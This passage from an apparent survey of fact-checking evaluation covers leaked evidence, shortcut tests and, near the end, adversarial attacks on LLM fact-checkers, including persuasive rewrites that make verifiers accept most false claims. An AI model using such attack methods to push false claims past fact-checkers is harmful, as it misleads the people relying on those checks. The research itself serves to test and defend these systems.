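By this count, fact-checkers refuted only 27% of the claims with evidence that directly contradicted them. Such evidence probably exists more often than that, because the count covers only the method the fact-checkers used, and journalists routinely trace sources even when a direct contradiction is available. The sample is also small and comes from two American sites. The shark claim shows that the problem is real, but nobody knows precisely how common it is.

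### Leaked evidence in the datasets

Glockner and colleagues then surveyed 16 datasets. Six, including SciFact, had no real-world false claims. Their creators had altered true claims, rephrased users' questions or collected claims that players invented in a game, which ensured that contradicting evidence existed. The other ten had real false claims, but none had evidence that was both sufficient and unleaked. Two had sufficient but leaked evidence, five had unleaked but insufficient evidence, and three had evidence that was both leaked and insufficient.

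Glockner and colleagues examined one of the last three, MultiFC, in detail. It contains claims from 26 fact-checking organisations, with evidence gathered through Google searches. They wrote a program that flagged evidence if it came from a fact-checking site or contained telltale words such as "hoax". It flagged evidence for about 70% of the 16,244 false or misleading claims. They then checked samples by hand and found leaked evidence for 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged ones. These figures suggest that about 77% of the false or misleading claims had leaked evidence. Only five of the 100 unflagged claims had refuting evidence and no leak.

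Blocking fact-checking sites would not have solved the problem, because other sites repeat their verdicts. For example, the verdict on a false claim about the will of the country singer Merle Haggard leaked through a Pinterest page that described the story as fake news.

To see whether a model would exploit such leaks, they trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's six ratings from the evidence alone. They tested it on 2,103 claims that had both leaked and unleaked evidence, giving it one kind at a time, and compared it with a baseline that used only the claim.

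| Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Leaked evidence, no claim | 0.585 |
| Unleaked evidence, no claim | 0.259 |
| Claim, no evidence | 0.295 |

On PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence, a BERT model that saw the evidence but not the claim did twice as well as one that read the claim. Without the leaks, the evidence was less useful than the claim's wording. The same test on Snopes claims showed no difference in macro-F1, because most of those claims were false and the model usually answered "false". The PolitiFact result shows that BERT depended on leaks, but the training data contained leaks too, so we can't tell how well a model could do after training on clean evidence.

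### Giving the model the published verdict

DeVerna and colleagues in effect ran a large test of the argument, although they designed it for another purpose. They asked 15 language models to predict PolitiFact's ratings for 6,137 claims, first without retrieval and then with summaries of PolitiFact articles. They also tested some models with built-in web search. The table shows macro-F1 for four of the models, and its last column gives the scores with six summaries per claim.

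| Model | No retrieval | Web search | PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |

Without retrieval, the standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32. Random guessing would score about 0.16 on this mix of ratings. Reasoning models did slightly better on average, though one did worse than its standard counterpart. Web search greatly improved the scores of OpenAI's models but did not improve Google's. The summaries raised the best standard model's score to 0.90, and GPT-4o with both search and summaries reached 0.92.

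DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models lack the right information rather than the ability to reason about it. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the database included the article on almost every test claim, which appeared among the first six results 98% of the time. A model could therefore score well by recognising the claim and copying the rating. The gain measures how well a system can find and reuse an existing check. No run excluded the matching article, so the results don't show how much the other summaries helped.

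Some of the gain from web search has the same origin. With web search, GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. In other cases, it may have retrieved that article or another organisation's fact check without linking to it. DeVerna and colleagues do not report separate scores for answers with and without the PolitiFact link, and they did not test breaking news.

The low scores without retrieval are weaker support for Glockner and colleagues' argument. Choosing between "half true" and "mostly false" is partly a matter of judgement, so a model can know the facts and still miss the rating. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026, did far better on AVeriTeC claims without evidence, although those verdicts are easier to predict and the model may have memorised some of the claims. Even so, scores of 0.1 to 0.3 don't show what current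 models can do.

### Matching claims to earlier checks

Reusing an old verdict is useful when the same claim comes up again. Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, analysed about 250,000 fact-checks in 95 languages and found that 11.7% of claims had been checked more than once. A third of these repeated claims appeared in more than one language. The 11.7% figure depends on how similar two claims must be to count as the same. It also understates the value of matching, because it counts only claims that fact-checkers checked repeatedly, and thousands of people can repost a claim that was checked only once.

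The 2021 study *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked* describes the same waste of effort, with 1,070 fact-checks of claims that another fact-checker had already debunked.

Old fact checks can be hard to find. *Are Fact-Checking Tools Helpful?* (2024) reports that Google's fact-check search returned nothing for 842 of 1,000 false claims. Some of those claims may still have been checked, since the tool finds an article only if its publisher has added a special label. Quelle and colleagues found that claims also change as they spread, especially between languages. DeVerna's retriever had an easier task because it searched with PolitiFact's own wording of each claim.

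A match with an earlier check can also mislead if the facts have since changed. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) gives the example of a claim about infection rates that is wrong today but correct next week. When no earlier check exists, a system should abstain, but in DeVerna's experiment, models often gave a rating even when the retriever had missed the right article. Matching thus helps with repeated claims, not with the new claims that Glockner's argument concerns.

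### Restricting the evidence by date

Newer datasets, including AVeriTeC, try to recreate what a fact-checker could have known at the time. QuanTemp++, a dataset of numerical claims, excludes more than 150 fact-checking sites and restricts its web searches to pages from before the claim, according to *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025). But *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that date filters on both Google and DuckDuckGo still let later information through.

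Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much scores rise when a model sees evidence published after the claim. They worked out publication dates for AVeriTeC's evidence and asked Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, to label 2,513 claims as supported or refuted. The model saw either all the evidence or only the evidence they could show was no newer than the claim.

| Claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only (%) | Accuracy, all evidence (%) |
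|---|---|---|---|
| With some earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| With none | 1,361 | 74.6 | 83.5 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2 | 84.4 |

Later evidence therefore adds about six points, but only about three when the model was given evidence in both conditions. This supports Glockner's argument, though the effect is far smaller than the one on BERT. On QuanTemp++ the effect was close to zero because nearly all the evidence predated the claims.

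Lu and Setiawan found a reliable publication date for only 40% of the evidence for AVeriTeC's claims and had to leave out most of the rest, so it would be wrong to conclude that 54% of the claims had no evidence when they appeared. They call the real share an important open question.

Restricting evidence by date also doesn't remove what the model memorised in training. Without any evidence, Qwen3-14B identified 42% of the true claims, but only 13% after Lu and Setiawan hid the names of people, places and organisations. GPT-2-XL, whose training text predates almost all the claims, had no similar drop. A stricter test would use claims made after the model's training ended.

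Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used recent news in *LiveFact* for this reason. Their 4,392 claims concern 737 events from November 2025, and models received the evidence available three days before the event, on the day itself or three days after it. Annotators considered 3,698 claims undecidable at the earliest date but only 1,598 on the day of the event. The more capable of the 22 models often identified the early evidence as insufficient.

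This suggests that evidence on widely reported events arrives quickly. But a language model wrote the claims from the collected news coverage, so by design most could be decided from it. Rumours like the shark claim have no such coverage. A date limit makes the test fairer, but it doesn't help when nobody has written a refutation.

### Letting agents investigate the source

An agent that chooses its own searches and pages could in principle trace a claim to its origin, as the fact-checkers did. *Attacks by Content* (2025) argues that agents need this kind of source criticism, including evidence about the claimant's trustworthiness. One proposed aid is the media background check, a summary of a source's ownership, political leaning and record of accuracy; *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024) describes how to generate them automatically. According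 to *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), only one earlier experiment, with 20 claims, had tested whether background checks improve verdicts. *MEDIAREF* (2026) still describes systems as often taking retrieved evidence at face value.

A publisher's rating doesn't show where a claim came from, and filtering by rating can make the origin harder to find. The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) discards pages from publishers with poor ratings. This filter could remove the satirical article about Obama's supposed cousin, which is the best evidence against that claim.

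Agents also tend to investigate too little. In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave eight models moderation tasks in which the visible information often pointed to the wrong decision and the decisive evidence was on another page. On tasks about suspicious Wikipedia edits, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each visited about 30% of the required pages, and the page that loaded automatically at the start accounted for most of that. Across all tasks, 12.6% of the runs contained invented facts.

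Hints about where to look increased the share of required pages visited by 3 percentage points on the Wikipedia tasks and 16 on tasks about customer disputes. Decisions on the Wikipedia tasks did not consistently improve, because the models had trouble revising a plausible first judgment. Newer models may investigate better. The tasks also tested moderation decisions, not how well an agent would trace a false claim back to the assumption or article behind it.

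## Diagnostic tests of whether models use the evidence

A verifier can return the right verdict without using the evidence. It may have learned in training that claims with certain wording are usually false, or its weights may retain the answer from pretraining. Accuracy alone can't show whether the verifier used the evidence, so researchers change the claim or the evidence in a way that should change the verdict, and check whether the verdict changes.

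### Predicting the verdict from the claim

A claim-only baseline is a model that researchers train and test without any evidence, to measure how well the claims alone predict the verdict. If it does better than guessing, a full verifier could be relying on the same clues in the claims.

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) fine-tuned BERT on FEVER's claims alone. The model predicted the correct verdict 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The UNC network, which won the 2018 competition and was given the evidence, scored only about eight points higher.

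Much of the clue was negation. FEVER's annotators made many false claims by negating true ones, so some phrases almost always came with the verdict "refuted":

| Phrase in the claim | Refuted, training set (%) | Refuted, development set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83 | 90 |
| yet to | 90 | 96 |
| refused to | 87 | 97 |
| failed to | 88 | 96 |
| unable to | 88 | 95 |

To find such phrases, the researchers scored every pair of a phrase w and a verdict l:

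LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log[p(l | w) / p(l)]

The first factor measures how often the phrase and the verdict occur together. The second measures how much more common the verdict is when the phrase is present. Without the first factor, a phrase that occurred only once, in a refuted claim, would top the list.

BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, which could also have supplied some of the answers. To separate the effect of the claims' wording from that of prior knowledge, the researchers trained an older network on the claims twice. It reached 57.3% with pretrained word embeddings, which carry some knowledge of the world, and 54.1% with random numbers in their place. Most of its advantage over guessing therefore came from patterns in FEVER's own claims.

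A claim-only score shows that a shortcut exists, but a verifier that also sees the evidence may not use it. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa reached 61.5% on FEVER from the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence, so the evidence clearly helped. Measuring how much the model still depends on the claim's wording requires cases where the wording and the evidence point to different verdicts.

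### The symmetric test

Schuster, Shah and colleagues built such cases by hand. They started with a FEVER claim and its evidence, then wrote a contrary claim and an invented passage that supports it. Crossing the two claims with the two passages gives four pairs. One of their examples, slightly shortened, concerns Aristotle:

| Claim | Evidence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle spent time in Athens. | He joined Plato's Academy in Athens. (real) | supported |
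| Aristotle spent time in Athens. | He never visited Athens. (invented) | refuted |
| Aristotle did not visit Athens. | He joined Plato's Academy in Athens. (real) | refuted |
| Aristotle did not visit Athens. | He never visited Athens. (invented) | supported |

A model that has learned to associate "did not" with "refuted" gets the first and third rows right and the other two wrong. No other claim-only rule can do better. Such a model must give a claim c the same answer f(c) both times, and the correct verdict is "supported" once and "refuted" once. Its accuracy on the two pairs is therefore

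([f(c) = supported] + [f(c) = refuted]) / 2 ≤ 1/2

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not.

The full set has 956 pairs, built from 239 FEVER pairs that the UNC network had judged correctly. That network's accuracy fell from 81.8% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the symmetric test, and BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Both models had evidently relied on something other than the evidence. The test doesn't show what, because a model that has memorized facts about Aristotle's life makes the same two errors as one that responds to the words "did not".

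A high score would show that a model compares the two texts, though the comparison could still be shallow. In the Aristotle example, a program that answers "supported" whenever both or neither of the texts contain a negation gets all four pairs right.

Early attempts to remove the shortcut helped little. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight in training to claims that broke the pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not". This raised BERT's symmetric score to 61.6% but lowered its ordinary score by 1.6 points. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) trained BERT alongside a deliberately weak network, so that BERT learned mostly from examples the weak one got wrong. This raised the symmetric score from 55.1% to 60.0%. The best method in the paper's comparison reached 66.3%.

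### Changing one fact in the evidence

Half the evidence in the symmetric set is made up, and its 956 pairs are too few to train on. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) instead used real factual changes in Wikipedia for *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. They collected about 200 million revisions and selected 305,000 edited sentences with a BERT classifier. Human annotators then confirmed that 107,056 of these edits changed a fact.

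For each edit, the annotators wrote two claims where possible, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. For instance, when an editor changed the Prius's sales figure from 4.7 to 5.264 million, the new sentence supported "more than 5 million" and refuted "less than 5 million". The annotators avoided copying exact figures because that would have made supported claims share more words with the evidence than refuted ones. The VitaminC dataset has about 489,000 claim-evidence pairs, including additional pairs made from FEVER in the symmetric style.

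A verifier that uses the evidence should change its verdict when the decisive fact changes. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, did so in 56% of cases after training on FEVER and in 86% after training on both FEVER and VitaminC. Adding VitaminC lowered its accuracy on FEVER by less than a point. For a larger version of ALBERT, it raised accuracy from 72.6% to 80.9% on the misleading claims of FEVER 2.0 and from 87.1% to 94.8% on the symmetric set. Even with FEVER training alone, the larger ALBERT scored far above BERT's 58.3% on the symmetric set in 2019. The two studies prepared their training data differently, so ALBERT's design may not be the only reason for the gap.

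By 2026 a small general model could do most of this without special training. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the part of VitaminC where the decisive change is a number. It also counted the pairs on which the model judged the claim correctly against both the old and the new sentence. A model that ignores the evidence always gets one of the two judgments wrong, so it scores zero.

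| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy (%) | Both halves of the pair right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 91.0 | 84.3 |
| Claims with altered numbers | 78.4 | 54.5 |
| VitaminC | 98.1 | 96.6 |
| Both datasets | 98.3 | 97.2 |

Such training can be narrow, as the second row shows. The model learned to detect altered numbers in claims but got worse at detecting them in evidence. It labelled the evidence "$24.9 million" as supporting the claim "grossed more than $25 million", apparently because it had learned to check whether two figures were close.

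### Taking the evidence away

A verifier that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" when the decisive passage is removed. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova et al. (2022) removed sentences or parts of sentences from gold evidence and gave the rest to BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. One FEVER claim is that North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1978, while the evidence describes a state in Southeast Asia "which existed from 1945 to 1976". If a model still answers "refuted" without that clause, it can't have got its answer from the evidence.

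Human annotators then judged whether the remaining text was still sufficient. In 1,000 cases where all three networks had kept their verdict, the annotators found the evidence insufficient in 430. In another 1,000 cases all three networks had switched to "not enough information", and the annotators agreed with 972 of those. The networks were wrong far more often when they kept a verdict than when they switched. They detected a missing date 63% of the time but a missing adverbial phrase only 21% of the time. Training on examples with removed evidence raised BERT's macro-F1 at recognising insufficient evidence from 0.58 to 0.75 on HoVer, a dataset whose claims combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

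Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, applied the idea to language models. Their procedure removes whatever evidence the model itself cites:

1. The model reads a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and returns a verdict and the numbers of the sentences that justify it.
2. A program deletes those sentences and gives the model the rest.
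3. The program repeats this until it has made four rounds of deletions.

All the claims have "supported" or "refuted" as their original verdict, so a model that depends on the evidence should be right at first and then abstain. Let a₀ be its accuracy with all the evidence and a₁ to a₄ its accuracy after each round, always measured against the original verdict. The researchers compute three scores, and a higher value is better for each:

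- immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀
- end-state score = 1 − a₄ / a₀
- overall score = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

A model whose accuracy drops from 80% to 20% after the first deletion has an immediate sensitivity of 0.75, or 75%. The table gives the results on FEVER as percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, all evidence | Immediate sensitivity | End-state score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
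| GPT-4o mini | 87.2 | 54.9 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 75.2 | 98.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83.2 | 67.0 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 43.8 | 67.9 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard fine-tuning | 96.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL | 95.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that LLMs without fine-tuning rely more on memory than on the evidence, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Three of the four models lost more than half their accuracy after the first deletion, and Gemini and Qwen kept less than 5% of theirs by the end. On SciFact and a set of COVID-19 claims, no model kept more than about 7%. A model that uses the evidence may also keep some accuracy after the first deletion, because another sentence may contain the same fact. Such repetition is less likely to explain accuracy that remains after four rounds, and on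 FEVER GPT-4o mini still had 22% of its original accuracy and Llama 32%.

The researchers also found that removing more of the evidence generally moved Llama's internal state towards the state produced by the claim alone. This only weakly suggests that Llama relies on memory, because removing evidence also makes the input itself more like the claim alone.

REAL, their proposed remedy, trains the model on each claim twice, once with the full text and once without the gold evidence. It minimises

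L = −log P(correct verdict and evidence | claim, full text) − log P(not enough information, no evidence | claim, text without the gold evidence)

FEVER's annotators did not mark every useful sentence, so the second text might still settle the claim. To prevent this, three language models search for further evidence, and the program also deletes any sentence that at least two of them choose.

The large contrast with standard fine-tuning is partly a result of the study's design. The researchers left out all claims labelled "not enough information", so standard fine-tuning gave the model no examples of abstaining, while REAL trained it on the same kind of deletion that the test uses. REAL's behaviour did carry over to other subjects, with an immediate sensitivity of 92% on SciFact and 96% on ClimateFEVER. But better abstention came with lower accuracy on ClimateFEVER, at 74.9% against 84.5%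 for standard fine-tuning. The study includes no model from 2026.

### Claims that fail only in combination

A verifier can also use the evidence but check too little of it. Suppose 80 patients enrolled in a trial, 30 left because the drug did not help, and 30 of the remaining 50 reported relief. The claim that the drug relieved pain in 60% of the patients who enrolled is false, because 60% is the rate among those who stayed, and the rate among all who enrolled is 37.5%. A verifier that looks only for a 60% success rate in the evidence will accept the claim.

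*When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) calls such claims compositionally infeasible. A careful verifier accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, while a careless one checks only the most prominent part. Most tests can't tell the two apart because their false claims contain an error in a prominent number or name, which both verifiers notice.

Liu and colleagues therefore kept the prominent part true. They took true claims from three datasets, on clinical trial reports (NLI4CT), scientific tables (SciTab) and charts (SciVer). GPT-5-mini listed five facts from the evidence behind each claim, combined them into intermediate relationships and drew conclusions from those. It then corrupted one relationship or conclusion, left the five facts unchanged, and wrote a false claim from the result. One of the researchers checked the claims and kept 583 of 685.

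Eight commercial models judged these claims, along with ordinary false claims and true ones from the same datasets. The table shows the error rates of four models in per cent.

| Model | Trials: ordinary false claims accepted | Trials: compositional claims accepted | Trials: true claims rejected | Charts: ordinary false claims accepted | Charts: compositional claims accepted | Charts: true claims rejected |
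|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 7.5 | 12.3 | 44.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4 | 13.8 | 24.3 | 5.2 | 16.9 | 47.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.9 | 23.2 | 13.9 | 12.2 | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.4 | 26.1 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 39.4 | 24.4 |

All eight models accepted compositional claims more often than ordinary false ones on all three datasets. They accepted between 9.0% (GPT-5.4 on tables) and 49.3% (GPT-4o mini on charts) of compositional claims. Some of the differences could be due to chance, such as GPT-5.4 accepting 7.0% of ordinary false claims and 9.0% of compositional ones on about 200 table claims. The models that accepted the fewest compositional claims also rejected many true ones, so part of their advantage comes from being stricter in general.

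Strict instructions had a similar effect. When instructed to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part, Gemini 3 Flash accepted fewer compositional claims but rejected more true ones. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on compositional examples also mainly made it reject more claims.

Listing the five relevant facts in the prompt brought no consistent improvement, so the errors did not come from overlooking them. Adding the relationships between the facts did help. The models apparently had trouble combining facts, which is a different problem from taking a shortcut. The claims may also be harder for people to judge, and the one researcher who checked them knew where each corruption was.

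### Telling knowledge from a shortcut

Some of these tests penalize models for using prior knowledge. A model that rejects the invented passage about Aristotle is factually correct but gets the test pair wrong. Prior knowledge can help a fact checker reject false pages that it retrieves, and one that believed every page would be easy to fool. Models also need background knowledge to understand evidence, as in the Kauai example. Schuster, Shah and colleagues allow models to use such background knowledge, provided that the verdict still depends on the evidence.

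A model relying on its memory can outscore a weaker model that uses retrieval. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 76.7 on AVeriTeC claims without retrieval, while a weaker model scored 72.0 with retrieval and 53.0 without it. On the multilingual dataset X-Fact, however, GPT-4.1 without retrieval scored lower than the weaker model with retrieval (62.8 against 73.0).

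The facts a model learns in training can go out of date. The claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win a Wimbledon title was correct until July 2019, when she won one. A model trained before then can judge the claim correctly now only if new evidence overrides what it learned in training.

A test can separate the effects of knowledge and wording by removing one and keeping the other. In the FEVER experiment, random embeddings removed the knowledge, and the network still did well. Lu and Setiawan hid the names in AVeriTeC claims to block recall, and in that test the model's success seemed to depend partly on memory.

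Researchers can also test models on claims they are unlikely to remember, such as those in *ClaimDB* (2026) about the contents of large databases. GPT-5-mini was the best of 30 models when it could query the databases. Without them, it was right 36.7% of the time, close to the one-third expected from guessing among three verdicts. Memory and the wording of the claims helped little, so a high score has to come from using the data.

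Using recent claims is a weaker safeguard. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) had six LLMs write fact-checking articles and compared their evidence with that in human-written ones. The overlap suggested that nearly all the models had been exposed to AVeriTeC's material. The overlap was smaller for claims from late 2025, but a number of those still appeared to be affected.

The gain from adding evidence is hard to interpret. Bernardelle and colleagues found that gold evidence raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy on HoVer claims only from 64% to 65%. With two possible verdicts, 65% accuracy is low enough that the model more likely failed to combine the evidence than already knew the answers.

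### What fine-tuning adds

BERT-type verifiers learned FEVER's give-away phrases from its labels. A prompted LLM has no such training for the task, but fine-tuning can teach it a new shortcut. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained BERT-type networks on SciFact claims, using a fixed placeholder instead of evidence wherever the correct verdict was "not enough information". The networks learned to recognise the placeholder. Their F1 was 1.00 on new examples with the placeholder and 0 on examples with relevant but insufficient evidence, where they never chose this verdict.

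Qwen2.5-7B, prompted without fine-tuning, had an F1 of 0.79 on the insufficient passages, partly because it chose "not enough information" too often in general. After the same placeholder training, its F1 fell to 0.05. Training on a mixture of empty, irrelevant and nearly sufficient evidence raised it to 0.82.

Aarnes and Setty saw a similar collapse with numbers. They altered the figures in true claims from QuanTemp, a dataset of real numerical claims, for example by changing an unemployment rate of 3.5% to "six percent". The models received each claim with its gold evidence and had to answer true or false. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B recognised 62.8% of the altered claims as false. After fine-tuning on unaltered claims, it recognised only 8.7%, although its accuracy on the true originals had risen to 95.8%. When the training data also included altered claims, it recognised 97.7%.

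GPT-5.4 Pro, with no fine-tuning, recognised 74.0% of the altered claims, but this figure understates its ability. In about a fifth of these claims, hash signs replaced the number and the expected answer was "false". GPT-5.4 Pro gave that answer 17% of the time, but it is debatable whether a claim with a missing number is false. Without these cases, its score would be about 87%. It did struggle with claims whose value was inverted, recognising only 39% of them, though there were just 52.

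Reliance on give-away phrases and placeholders is therefore mainly a problem in fine-tuned models, including carelessly fine-tuned LLMs. LLMs that have not been fine-tuned for the task have two other weaknesses. They sometimes return a verdict even after the evidence for it has been removed, although the removal tests covered only models from 2024 and 2025. They also accept claims whose parts look right separately but are false in combination, and GPT-5.4, from 2026, still accepted 9% to 12% of such claims.

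## Adversarial tests: reworded claims and planted evidence

Someone who wants a false claim to get past a fact checker can choose the claim's wording and publish documents for the retriever to find. In adversarial tests, researchers imitate both tactics by altering claims or evidence to try to make the system fail, then compare its accuracy before and after.

### When a failure counts

An altered claim is a fair test of a system only if the researchers still know the correct verdict and a reader can still understand the claim. "Of all the islands in Fiji, Kauai is the largest" is fair because it is false for the same reason as the original claim. "Kauai is one of the larger Pacific islands" is not a fair test because it may well be true. "The largest island there is Kauai" is also unfair because a reader can't tell which country "there" refers to.

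*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 38 attacks on claims and 13 on evidence, counts an attack as effective only if it meets both conditions. The usual measures don't check for them. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these measures often count a rewrite as a success even though it corrupts the claim's meaning. It instead splits each claim into subject, relation, object and modifier, and looks for changes in those parts. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which attacks LLM fact checkers that search the web, also checks validity.

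### FEVER 2.0

The second FEVER competition, held in 2019, was a contest between attackers and defenders. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, set out its design. Builders submit fact checkers, breakers write claims to defeat them, and fixers try to repair the weaknesses. The scoring discourages unfair claims. A breaker receives

adjusted potency = (share of submitted claims that meet the guidelines) × (average of 1 − FEVER score over all systems)

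Suppose the systems average a FEVER score of 0.2 on a breaker's accepted claims, but the organisers reject half of what the breaker submitted. The breaker's score is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. A builder's score, called resilience, is their system's FEVER score on all the accepted claims.

Thorne and Vlachos also built a sample attack from 65 rewriting rules. FEVER contains the claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which is false because D'Antoni produced the film and Peter Yates directed it. One kind of rule rewords this as "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt", which is still false. Another inserts "not", which makes the claim true.

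The attack lowered the accuracy of six systems, including the four best from 2018, by 11 to 29 points. Of the 65 rules, 42 reversed the verdict by negating the claim, so some of the loss probably comes from the link between negation and "refuted" that Schuster and colleagues found in the same year. Some labels may also have been wrong. One rule turns "X was born in Y" into "X was never born" and reverses the verdict. It would label "X was never born" as "supported" if the original claim gave the wrong birthplace.

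Other attacks from the period were more effective. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, claims that required reasoning about numbers and subsets led to wrong verdicts more than 80% of the time on average.

Newer systems do much better on the FEVER 2.0 claims. Training on VitaminC helped, and the verifier that Pavlíček and colleagues tested in 2026 did only moderately worse on these claims than on ordinary FEVER claims.

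### Informal wording and small edits

People on social media don't write like FEVER's annotators, so Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) used a language model trained on dialogue to rewrite FEVER claims in a conversational style (*How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*). According to the survey, the recall of one retriever, which looks up Wikipedia pages, fell from 90% to 72.2% on the rewritten claims.

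Informal wording seems to do less harm when the verifier already has the right evidence. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues gave three verifiers informal versions of FEVER claims together with gold evidence, and accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 points. The two studies used different models to rewrite the claims, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers should look first at the search query.

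Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, tested smaller edits on BERT and on three LLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma). The survey lists 17 kinds of edit, including typing errors, visually similar characters and added phrases that are true by definition. All four models were vulnerable. Gemma was the most robust when given a plain prompt or a few examples, Llama 3 failed most often, and Mistral did better when it wrote out its reasoning. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

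Changes to numbers affected larger models too. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered the figures in numerical claims, sometimes so that the correct verdict changed. Accuracy fell by up to 62%, depending on the kind of alteration, even in leading commercial systems. In their 2026 work, GPT-5.4 Pro's results also varied greatly with the kind of change.

### Claims rewritten to persuade

Real disinformation often relies on rhetoric, which tests using typing errors and synonyms don't imitate. Leite and colleagues started with 23 persuasion techniques from research on propaganda, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and deliberate vagueness. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B to rewrite each test claim once with each technique while keeping the facts and approximate length. They then discarded eight techniques that too often changed the correct verdict or made the claim impossible to check,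 leaving 15.

The experiments used 6,666 claims from FEVER and 7,389 from FEVEROUS, all labelled true or false. The three verifiers were RoBERTa, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), each fine-tuned to choose between those labels. In the main test, the verifiers received gold evidence.

The researchers simulated two attackers. One picks a technique at random, while the other can try every version on the verifier and uses the one that pushes it furthest towards the wrong answer. The table shows accuracy with gold evidence. For comparison, it includes synonym replacement, the most damaging of six simpler rewordings.

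| Verifier | Dataset | Original claims | Synonyms | Persuasion, random technique | Persuasion, most damaging version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | FEVER | 0.943 | 0.845 | 0.764 | 0.164 |
| Llama 3 8B | FEVER | 0.903 | 0.815 | 0.761 | 0.127 |
| Mistral 7B | FEVER | 0.914 | 0.833 | 0.760 | 0.150 |
| RoBERTa | FEVEROUS | 0.894 | 0.857 | 0.726 | 0.250 |
| Llama 3 8B | FEVEROUS | 0.850 | 0.821 | 0.765 | 0.354 |
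| Mistral 7B | FEVEROUS | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.765 | 0.216 |

Rewriting claims with a randomly chosen rhetorical technique lowered the verifiers' scores by 8.5 to 17.9 points, mostly through errors on true claims. Among the FEVER claims that RoBERTa had judged correctly before rewriting, it then rejected 39% of the true ones and accepted only 7% of the false ones. On FEVEROUS the figures were 45% and 4%. Someone spreading false claims would therefore gain little from choosing a technique at random. But choosing the most effective version of each claim made RoBERTa accept 76% of the false claims on FEVER and 43% on FEVEROUS.

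Deliberate vagueness worked best, making RoBERTa accept 38% of false FEVER claims and 15% of false FEVEROUS claims even when it was given the gold evidence. Insulting a person or changing the subject worked less than 5% of the time.

Vagueness also made the evidence harder to retrieve. It lowered recall at 5 by 0.53 on FEVER and 0.56 on FEVEROUS for BM25, and by 0.42 and 0.45 for the dense retriever Contriever. Averaged over all 15 techniques, recall fell much less, by 0.17 and 0.16 for BM25 and by 0.08 and 0.12 for Contriever.

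### How far the persuasion result holds

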